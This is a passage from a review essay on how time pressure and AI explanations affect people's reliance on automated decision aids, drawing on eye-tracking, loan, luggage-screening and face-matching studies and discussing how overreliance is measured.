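With explanations, the part of the screen that held the suggestions took up a median of 23.7% of participants' viewing time, up from 18.8%. The share for the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The average times in seconds show where the extra attention came from:

| Part of the screen | Without explanations | With explanations |
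|---|---|---|
| Suggestions and any explanations | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| List of broken scheduling rules | 11 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Shift schedule | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |

The totals are almost identical, at 163 and 162 seconds. On average, participants took the time for reading explanations from the time they spent looking at the schedule, as if they had a fixed amount of time for the task. However, individual times varied a great deal, and Rollwagen and colleagues treat only the change in shares as reliable.

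Participants accepted about as many of the six suggestions with explanations (4.50) as without (4.44), and were about equally confident in their decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent verification and reassured people rather than giving them evidence to weigh. They liken this to *placebic* explanations, which increase trust regardless of their content. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

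This reading of the scheduling study is plausible, but planners may instead have spent less time on the schedule because the explanations helped them check it faster. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows to count the nurses on one shift and can skip the rest of the schedule. The researchers could not tell these two readings apart because they did not score the suggestions as right or wrong. They would have had to include some bad suggestions and count how many people accepted them.

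Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and physicians whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. An AI system's answer appeared alongside each of the 24 images and was wrong for six of them. Half of the participants could click a button to open an *evidence card*, which named a region of the image to inspect and a feature to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card contained no confidence score, heatmap or further diagnosis, so participants had to look at the X-ray to use it. Han and colleagues report no time limit.

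When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the cards moved their gaze between the AI system's answer and the image an average of 8.52 times, compared with 6.04 times for those without cards. They also looked at the image for longer, 5.12 seconds against 4.26. The cards made less difference when the advice was right, so the extra checking was concentrated on the cases that needed it.

Participants still spent about the same share of their time on the image. They spent longer on the case as a whole, whereas in the scheduling study, time on the explanations seems to have replaced time on the evidence. Judging by Han and colleagues' figures, people with cards took roughly eight seconds over an image with wrong advice, while people without them took between six and seven. An extra second is a small delay when checking for a possible lung problem. But under a tight, fixed deadline,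 participants would not have had that second, and we don't know whether they would then have opened the card, looked at the image or simply accepted the advice.

More looking did not always lead to a better decision. Participants with cards rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence that the cards improved diagnosis. They also warn that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty or a more demanding screen. The group with cards also included more medical students (15 of 28, against 11 of 28), who may look back and forth more because they have less experience.

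We can't attribute the contrast between the two studies to the content of the explanations alone, because one involved schedules and the other X-rays, and the scheduling staff saw every explanation automatically while the X-ray readers had to open theirs. Still, the content is a likely reason for the difference. A planner can read "reduction of overstaffing", find it reasonable and move on without looking at the schedule. An X-ray reader who is told "Look at the lower corner of the lung" can't use that explanation to judge the advice without looking there. In terms of the five steps from explanation to correction, the planner can easily stop after reading, while the X-ray reader is prompted to go on to the comparison with the evidence.

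### Rated usefulness and observed attention

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking people whether they found them useful, but people's answers can be quite different from their behavior. Nagendran and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to rate the explanations from 0 to 4, and the average for explanations in general was 3.2. But physicians who rated a type of explanation more highly did not look at it more, and this was true of all four types.

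The lowest-rated type of explanation listed the past cases that had most influenced the AI system. It scored only 1.4, yet physicians looked at it 6.1 times as much as they would have by chance, given the space it took up, the highest figure of the four types. A ranked chart of the most important patient data got the least attention by the same measure, at 3.3 times the chance level. The list of past cases contained more text, so physicians may have looked at it longer because it was harder to take in.

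The ratings could still be right despite the mismatch. A physician might understand a chart at a glance and find it very useful, or struggle through a list of old cases and get nothing from it. But a developer can't use a high rating as evidence that operators read an explanation, or a long viewing time as evidence that it helped them. To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers need to give them some wrong advice and see how they respond.

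Rollwagen and colleagues found a similar gap. Of their participants' 49 comments about explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. Several people said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but participants accepted no more of the advice with explanations than without them. Three of the 16 participants had not noticed the explanations, even though they had no deadline and the text was directly below each suggestion.

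The same people can also give different answers when asked in different ways. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, showed 11 experienced controllers and 10 students an algorithm's solutions to conflicts between aircraft paths. One version of the display showed only the proposed routes. The other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with green for safe changes of course and red for those that would bring aircraft too close together. The researchers report no deadline for using either version.

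In questionnaires, participants were somewhat more willing to use the version with the heatmap, with no clear difference between experts and students. In interviews, however, the experts favoured the version without it. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought this kind of explanation would be more valuable in training and planning, where time is less critical, than in live control.

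Cartocci and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity and found that an index of mental workload was slightly lower with the heatmap. They did not track gaze, so we don't know how long anyone looked at it. Lower workload might mean that the heatmap made the solution easier to check, or that people who saw it felt less need to check. The researchers mention earlier work in which controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the system or had to document a decision, and often did not need them when they agreed. This fits well with the short viewing times that Spillner and colleagues recorded when the AI system agreed with participants.

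### Choosing not to see an explanation

Some people deliberately turn down AI explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers who used an AI system's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the system's prediction of how risky each borrower was, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. Neither account mentions a deadline.

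Pay affected whether participants looked at the explanation. Chan randomly assigned them either to a bonus that depended on whether borrowers repaid or to pay that did not, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). Participants with the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction and to avoid the explanation, particularly if they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to auditing for fairness, they skipped the explanation about ten percentage points more often than the other group. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

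Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. When explanations revealed that the system had marked down borrowers for being female or not White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them part of their bonus. By not looking at the explanations, they could follow the profitable advice without finding out whether it was based on gender or race.

Operators who must work quickly may face a similar temptation, although Chan did not test this. Suppose a manager judges staff by the number of cases they complete. An operator who finds a problem by reading an explanation has to investigate it, which could take ten minutes, but can approve the case and move on if they never open the explanation. Reading takes only a few seconds, so the operator would skip it mainly to avoid a possible investigation.

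People may also turn down an explanation because they don't realise how it could help them. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between profit and fairness and asked participants to assess a loan that the AI system had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would show whether the gap was the reason for the label. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which is no reason to expect a default.

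This news made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to tell whether the label was due to the gap, which would make it a mistake, or to something else, which would give them reason to take it seriously. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explicitly took them through the reasoning.

Operators often know something that the AI system doesn't, and an explanation can show them whether that knowledge matters. If they undervalue explanations in these cases, as Chan's participants did, they will skip some that would have been worth the time. People may well weigh the benefit of an explanation against the effort of using it, but estimate the benefit poorly. An organisation therefore can't conclude that an explanation is worthless just because its operators ignore it.

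## How reliance on AI advice is measured

Researchers studying time pressure can draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour, depending on what they count. Suppose a passport officer compares 100 travellers with their photographs and records "same" or "different" for each. The officer then sees the AI's answer and can change their own.

The aid is right in 90 cases. The officer's first answer is also right in 70 of these, and the officer switches to the aid's answer in 12 of the other 20. The aid is wrong in 10 cases. The officer's first answer contains the same mistake in five of these. In the other five, the officer's first answer is right, but the officer switches to the aid's wrong answer twice.

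| Measure | Formula | This officer | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | No |
| Switching after disagreement | switches to the aid's answer ÷ disagreements | 14 ÷ 25 = 56% | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the aid was right | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept ÷ cases where only the officer was right | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | Yes |
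| Negative consultations | right answers changed after wrong advice ÷ all cases | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% | Yes |

Overreliance is usually measured as agreement with wrong advice, which researchers can calculate even when people see the advice before they answer. But five of this officer's seven acceptances were mistakes the officer had made before seeing any advice. Counting only the times a person switches to the AI system's answer after disagreeing with it leaves those cases out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as this kind of switching, because when a person and an AI system give the same answer, nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) and split the disagreements by who was right.

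Rosbach and colleagues calculate the rate of negative consultations by dividing their number by all aided cases, which gives this officer a rate of 2%. But the officer could have been misled in only five cases and was misled in two of them, or 40%. A low rate may therefore mean only that the aid was seldom wrong.

Most researchers now collect a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them did so. Without first answers, researchers can still estimate switching for a group. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions. Where a dataset had no first answers, the paper compared people who saw advice with people who did not. If 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI system about a case, but only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has changed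 the answers of about a quarter of those who would have disagreed. This method can't identify which individuals changed their minds, so it can't count negative consultations.

Even when a study records a first answer before giving advice, some switches are not caused by the advice. In one of the datasets, endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips and then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some diagnoses would have changed anyway, because people are not perfectly consistent. Researchers could measure how many by having a group answer twice without advice.

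### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial influence. Let *I* be a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. The weight of advice is

$$\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. Averaging the two estimates in this way is sensible if they are independent and equally good. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average. The average weight would also be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it, so it doesn't show how individuals behaved.

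The formula fails when the initial estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also gives values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist moves away from the advice, to 15%, the weight is −0.25, and if they overshoot to 45%, it is 1.25. Some researchers replace such values with 0 or 1, which discards information about unusual reactions. A normalised version always stays within the range:

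$$\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

However, this version ignores direction. Moving from 20% down to 15% scores 0.17, the same as moving up to about 23%. It also gives an odd result when the initial estimate equals the advice. If both are 40% and the pathologist changes to 50%, the score is 0.5, as if the pathologist had partly adopted the advice, even though it gave no reason to move. Both versions require an initial estimate, and neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

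### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general leaning towards one response. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts after disagreeing with it, and *W* the share of wrong advice. The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

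$$d' = z(H) - z(W), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(W)]$$

The *sensitivity* d′ is 0 for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong and rises as they get better at it. The *bias* c is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it. The passport officer, with *H* at 60% and *W* at 40%, has a sensitivity of 0.51 and a bias of 0.

Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI system accepted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answers. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have accepted 58% of the right advice and 42% of the wrong, doubling overreliance even though they judged the advice equally well. With no sensitivity and the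 same bias, they would have accepted about 27% of both. A deadline could reduce either bias or sensitivity, but only a loss of sensitivity would mean that hurried people are worse at judging the advice.

When people see the advice first, researchers can calculate these figures from all cases instead of only the disagreements, but the results then mean something different. The same officer would have a sensitivity of 0.82 and a bias of −0.94. The officer would appear to lean heavily towards the aid because the 75 answers that already matched it would count as acceptances.

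Leaning towards an aid can be the right choice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a signal-detection analysis from 2023, shows that a person who wants the best expected result should need less evidence to report a threat when the system raises an alert, and more when it doesn't.

### Why hurried people may switch more often

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found that people switched to an automated aid's answer more often after a shorter look at the faces. They suggest that hurried people make more mistakes unaided, so they disagree more often with an accurate aid and have more opportunities to switch.

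A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an aid is 92% accurate, and an officer working alone is right 68% of the time without a deadline and 62% with one. Each case has two possible answers, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, the officer switches to the aid's answer 45% of the time, with or without a deadline.

If *h* is the officer's accuracy and *a* the aid's, they disagree in a share of cases equal to

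$$h(1-a) + (1-h)a$$

This comes to 34.9% without the deadline and 39.9% with it. Multiplying by 0.45 gives the share of cases in which the officer switches, which rises from 15.7% to 18.0%. Other measures change too, although the officer's readiness to switch does not:

| Measure | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, as a share of all cases | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 45% | 45% |
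| Final answers that match the aid | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Negative consultations, as a share of all cases | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Final answers that are right | 78.8% | 75.5% |

The deadline would appear to increase reliance on the aid if a researcher counted how often the officer switched answers or accepted wrong advice, but to reduce it if the researcher counted matching answers or negative consultations. The aid also appears more helpful under the deadline, raising accuracy by 13.5 percentage points instead of 10.8, but only because the officer makes more mistakes for it to correct.

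Real people may also become more willing to switch to the AI's advice when they are rushed and unsure of themselves. Dividing the number of switches by the number of disagreements would show that change, while dividing by all cases would mix it with the effect of the extra disagreements.

### Disagreements about what counts as overreliance

In that example, acceptance of wrong advice rises only because the officer and the aid make the same mistake more often. Researchers disagree about whether to count such cases as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches among the 22 studies. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, under which accepting any wrong advice is overreliance. Another ten used the relative measures, which leave out shared mistakes. The other two asked whether the technology had a good or bad influence on the decision. Under this view, a shared mistake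 is "detrimental reliance".

Excluding cases where the operator and the AI make the same mistake makes it easier to isolate the influence of the advice, but it can hide the danger of the AI confirming a wrong answer. An operator who doubted their first answer might have checked it again if the AI had not agreed with it.

Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI system each are to be right. When the officer in the example disagrees with the aid, the aid is right 84% of the time without the deadline and 88% with it. Unless something helps the officer spot the exceptions, switching every time maximises accuracy. An officer who switches 45% of the time therefore relies on the aid too little, even while accepting nearly two-thirds of its wrong advice. Guo and colleagues judge decisions by their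 expected payoff, so the conclusion could change if missing an impostor were far worse than delaying a genuine traveller.

Guo and colleagues also separate the loss from following the AI system too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the system is right in six of ten disagreements, and a person follows it six times. The overall rate is right, but if two of those six are the system's mistakes, the person also rejected it twice when it was right. Four answers are wrong, and all of the loss comes from following the system in the wrong cases. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI system. People did follow it somewhat too often, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong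 questions.

Researchers also disagree about whether a correct decision is enough to show appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the correctness of the final decision as its main measure, which doesn't require people to give an answer before they see the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers too often conflate correct decisions with appropriate reliance. For example, if an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, an operator who accepts every recommendation gets 80 right. An operator who rejects ten wrong recommendations and ten right ones also gets 80 right, but only this second operator catches any errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* partly avoids this problem by also reporting how often people accept and override right and wrong advice.

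Measures based on whether someone accepts or rejects a single answer also describe some work with AI poorly. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how many steps a task would have taken without an AI tool and calculate the share that the tool saved. Someone who takes 11 steps instead of an estimated 20 scores 0.45. In an experiment with 40 software developers, scores averaged 0.45 with a one-hour limit and 0.31 with a four-hour limit (p = 0.018 for the difference).

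The share of AI-written code that developers kept also rose, from 5% to 15%, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.072). Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects reliance better. With so few participants, the gap between the two measures' p-values is weak evidence for this. They also assumed that time pressure increases reliance, and judged the measures by whether they showed the increase. Delegating more steps when time is short may be sensible, so a higher score isn't evidence of automation bias.

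### An experiment that could separate the effects

Researchers who want to separate the effects of the deadline, the advice and the explanation would need five versions of each case: no advice, right advice, right advice with an explanation, wrong advice, and wrong advice with an explanation. People would judge each version under a short and a long deadline, making ten conditions.

Let *E*₀ be the error rate without advice and *E*₁ the error rate with wrong advice and no explanation. The harm done by the wrong advice is *E*₁ − *E*₀, and the researchers would compare this harm under the two deadlines. In the constructed example it is 62.6 − 32 = 30.6 percentage points without the deadline and 65.9 − 38 = 27.9 with it. The harm shrinks because a hurried officer has fewer right answers to lose. Dividing by the accuracy without advice corrects for this:

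$$\frac{E_1-E_0}{1-E_0}$$

The result is 45% under both deadlines, which is the officer's true readiness to switch. This calculation doesn't use people's initial answers, so it also works for experiments in which people see the advice before they answer.

The benefit of the explanation is *E*₁, the error rate when wrong advice comes without an explanation, minus the error rate when the same advice comes with one. If that benefit is smaller under the short deadline, time pressure has made the explanation less useful. The experiment also includes right advice because an explanation that merely makes people suspicious would reduce errors on wrong advice but lead them to reject right advice as well.

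All ten conditions need the same cases, with different people seeing different versions, because the cases that an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues found that when one person was right and the AI system was wrong, a second person working alone was right only 47% of the time. Comparing the system's real mistakes with its successes therefore partly compares hard cases with easy ones. Researchers can avoid this by giving some people right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, but they then have to invent some of the mistakes, which may not resemble those of a real system.

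### Too few mistakes to study

Automation bias is easiest to see when the aid is wrong, which happens rarely with a good aid. If an aid is 92% accurate, a participant has to judge 250 cases to see wrong advice 20 times. That takes about 42 minutes at ten seconds a case and more than four hours at a minute a case. Negative consultations are even rarer, because they can occur only when the person's first answer was right.

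Experiments often show each person very few pieces of wrong advice. Hua and colleagues used two for each viewing time and list this as a limitation. Suppose 100 people each see two pieces of wrong advice under each of two deadlines and accept about half. If all the judgements are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the deadlines is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a five-point rise in acceptance. Testing whether an explanation helps less under a deadline requires comparing four such groups of judgements, which increases the margin to about 14 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many judgements.

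Signal detection measures are particularly fragile when a person sees few AI mistakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose them for testing how well job candidates check an AI system's work. These measures use the *z*-scores of acceptance rates, which are infinite at 0% and 100%. Such rates are common when a person sees only two mistakes. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. With two trials, each additional mistake a person accepts then lowers their measured sensitivity by almost 1, more than twice the average sensitivity implied by the ten datasets.

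Researchers can make the aid less accurate to obtain more mistakes, but participants may notice and trust it less. Longer sessions also provide more mistakes, but participants get tired and gain practice. Recruiting more people avoids both problems, but it is expensive when the participants have to be pathologists or air traffic controllers.

Having each person work both with and without a deadline makes better use of scarce participants, but habits can carry over from one block to the next, as they may have done when Swaroop and colleagues removed their countdown. Suppose a deadline raises acceptance of wrong advice by ten points, and people who start with the deadline keep half of that increase after it ends, so they show a difference of only five points between blocks. If half of the participants start with the deadline and half without, the average difference will be 7.5 points, so balancing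 the order does not remove the distortion. Researchers can check for it by comparing only each person's first block, but this discards half of the already scarce mistakes.

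## Experiments on advice without explanations

Most experiments on decision aids and time pressure show people the advice with no reasons attached. They show how a deadline affects people's use of advice alone, but not whether explanations help. Some early results were encouraging. In 2009, Stephen Rice and David Keller reported that time pressure could improve decisions made with a very reliable aid. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendation and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

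Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants depended on the aid more when they had less time. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when reliability was low.

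### Why following the aid can help

A short formula shows when more reliance is an improvement. Suppose a person working alone is right in a share *h* of cases and the aid is right in a share *a*. When the two disagree, the person adopts the aid's answer in a share *r* of cases, and does so equally often whether the aid is right or wrong. The person's final accuracy is

$$F = h + r(a-h)$$

A person's score ranges from *h*, their own accuracy, if they never follow the aid over their own judgment, to *a*, the aid's accuracy, if they always do. Following the aid more often raises the score if the aid is more accurate than the person and lowers it if the aid is less accurate.

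A deadline usually lowers a person's own accuracy (*h*) and may raise the share of disagreements in which they give way to the aid (*r*). With an aid that is 95% accurate, a person who is right 80% of the time alone and gives way in 30% of disagreements would reach a final accuracy of 80 + 0.3 × 15 = 84.5%. If a deadline cuts their own accuracy to 70% but makes them give way 70% of the time, their final accuracy rises to 70 + 0.7 × 25 = 87.5%. With an aid that is only 65% accurate, the same changes would lower their final accuracy from 75.5% to 66.5%.

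Tunstall and Rice varied the difficulty of the search and found that time pressure brought less benefit when targets were easy to find. The formula also accounts for this result. A person who can find the target unaided is already nearly as accurate as a good aid, so *a* − *h* is small and following the aid adds little accuracy.

Rice and Keller's explanation for why hurried people follow a good aid more consistently, as summarised by McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, is that people switch to more intuitive decisions when they have no time to process the information fully. An older experiment without automation offers a parallel. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned to predict which of two outcomes would follow a cue. In one comparison, time pressure led them to predict the likelier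 outcome more often, which improved their performance. People with plenty of time may lose accuracy by trying to guess the exceptions. If one outcome occurs 80% of the time, someone who predicts it every time is right 80% of the time, while someone who predicts it on a random 80% of occasions is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

People may also keep following an aid after the time pressure ends. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students a 95% reliable aid for two sessions. Students who worked under time pressure in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they were still hurried, and they kept following the aid when they had time to overrule it. This habit is useful as long as the aid stays 95% reliable, but it would make people slower to notice if the aid became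 less accurate, perhaps because an airport installed new cameras.

In their drone study, Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be used to stop people from depending too little on highly reliable systems. This could raise average accuracy, but it is a strange way to manage someone whose job is to catch the aid's mistakes. If there are two possible answers and the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the person in the example accepts 44% of wrong advice without the deadline and 79% with it. The deadline makes them three percentage points more accurate overall but much worse at catching the aid's mistakes, which the aid can't do itself.

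### Asking for help with a strike plan

People can also rely more on automation by asking for it more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants assign missiles to missions. Each assignment had to meet firm rules about warheads and navigation equipment, and a good plan also did well on softer criteria, such as the chance of hitting the target. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the firm rules but usually wasn't the best available.

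The researchers analysed data from 16 people, most of them from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Everyone completed two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes to finish a plan. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not change significantly. The frequency of three common action sequences, which made up about 85% of what participants did, did not change significantly either, so the researchers found no clear change of strategy.

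The new orders shortened the time but also made the existing plan obsolete, so a planner with an hour left would have had the same reason to ask for a new one. Boussemart and colleagues checked that people used the automation about equally often in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios. That rules out a difference in difficulty up to that point, but it can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the new orders. With 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a real change of strategy.

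In interviews afterwards, some participants explained why they had not used the automation. Several said they should have used it after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others distrusted an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as suboptimal, or thought learning it wasn't worth the effort. The best performer under time pressure considered the computer's plan good enough, asked for one, and used the time this left to improve it by changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

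### Advice before or after the inspection

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had an aid with low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before the inspection in the first experiment, and after the inspection but before the final decision in the second.

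When the advice came first, people did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, only those who worked alone did worse with the shorter time. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid, so neither reproduced the benefit that Rice and Keller reported. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

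Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can protect people from the effects of time pressure, but only if they make their own assessment before receiving its advice. This result is one of the main arguments for having people judge first when they work under a deadline. However, the order of work changed only between experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

Later papers give conflicting accounts of this research. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite the luggage experiments among their evidence that time pressure may increase over-reliance. They also say that time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, but this was true only when the advice came first. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that reliance decreases in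 time-critical situations.

Part of the problem may be that two papers have been confused. The luggage study appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2022, and some reference lists also give 2022 for *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a visual search study by the same two researchers. Neither abstract reports that people relied on an aid less when they were hurried. The luggage study's abstract covers how well people performed, not how much they relied on the aid.

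The formula shows how someone could draw either conclusion from the luggage results. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aid is 95% accurate, and that people alone are right 80% of the time with nine seconds and 70% with 4.5. With nine seconds, people who give way to the aid in 40% of disagreements reach 86% accuracy. If the shorter time lowers aided accuracy by the same ten points, to 76%, then *r* has fallen from 40% to 24%. If aided accuracy stays at 86%, *r* has risen to 64%. The first pattern resembles the results of the experiment with advice first, and the second resembles those of the experiment with advice afterwards. A lack of significant difference doesn't prove that two effects are equal, but anyone who cites the paper as evidence about reliance should at least say which experiment they mean.

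### How much people search before deciding

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each X-ray image people looked at, because final answers don't show whether someone checked the advice. The full image appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath.

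The analysis covered 45 novices. About half had five seconds for each image and the rest had ten. Everyone did half of the task alone and half with an aid that was 85% accurate. The aid's verdict appeared before the image and stayed on the screen. Most of the aid's mistakes were false alarms.

People with five seconds were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for people with ten. The aid slightly lowered participants' accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%, as the formula would predict for an aid less accurate than its user. The shorter time limit reduced accuracy by 9.4 points on images with a weapon and 4.0 points on images without one. An answer that came too late counted as "no weapon", so participants may have missed some weapons because they had not finished searching.

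People who saw no weapon stopped searching earlier when they had less time, and also when they had advice from the aid. On average, people uncovered 47% of an image that held no weapon and 27% of an image that did, because they could stop once they found the weapon. This gap was 22.7 percentage points with a ten-second limit and 16.8 with a five-second limit. It was 22.0 points for people working alone and 18.0 for people with the aid. But the researchers found no measure on which the shorter time increased the effect of the aid, and concluded that there was no evidence of greater dependence under pressure.

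Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differed from Rice's. Their deadline was milder, their aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was easy enough that people did well to trust themselves. The last reason fits the people with ten seconds. Averaged over the blocks with and without the aid, their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones was 2.81 on a scale similar to d′, and the aid's was 2.59. People with five seconds scored only 1.96, so by this measure they would have gained from following the aid more. They didn't follow it more, perhaps because they hadn't noticed how much the deadline had reduced their accuracy. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest increase in reliance, with fewer than 25 people for each deadline.

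The hurried participants relied more on their own expectations. The same quarter of the image contained 70% of the weapons. People with ten seconds found weapons equally well wherever they were, while people with five seconds were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was somewhere unexpected. An operator under pressure may therefore fall back on a familiar rule about where to look, which can reduce the aid's influence.

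Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. In both of the study's experiments, time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with the aid. People searched less under time pressure, and less again when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as people following the automation without checking it thoroughly.

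That behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, but on average it did no visible damage because the aid was nearly always right. Searching less could do harm in the rare cases when such an aid fails.

### Faces that disappear

Hua and colleagues studied such failures separately, using the passport officer's task of comparing two faces. They showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of faces, a third each for two, five and ten seconds. After the faces vanished, participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's answer and gave a final one, with no time limit. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the aid was right 92.3% of the time.

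| Time to view the faces | First answers right | Final answers right | Switched answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The figures for first answers are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. Participants gained 14.8 points from the aid after two seconds and 12.2 after ten, a statistically significant difference. They also switched answers significantly more often after two seconds.

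Hua and colleagues call this greater reliance on the aid, but the extra disagreements seem to explain nearly all of the increase. The formula provides a way to check this. Participants closed 50% of the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's after two seconds, 51% after five seconds, and 49% after ten. Their willingness to defer to the aid when they disagreed with it apparently hardly changed.

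The effect of time pressure is less clear when the aid was wrong. For the aid's mistakes, Hua and colleagues chose six pairs that a real face-recognition system had scored close to its threshold, two for each viewing time. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every viewing time, by 44% of participants' first accuracy on those pairs after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The drop was larger at the two shorter times, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and two mistakes per viewing time are too few to show whether time pressure makes wrong advice more harmful.

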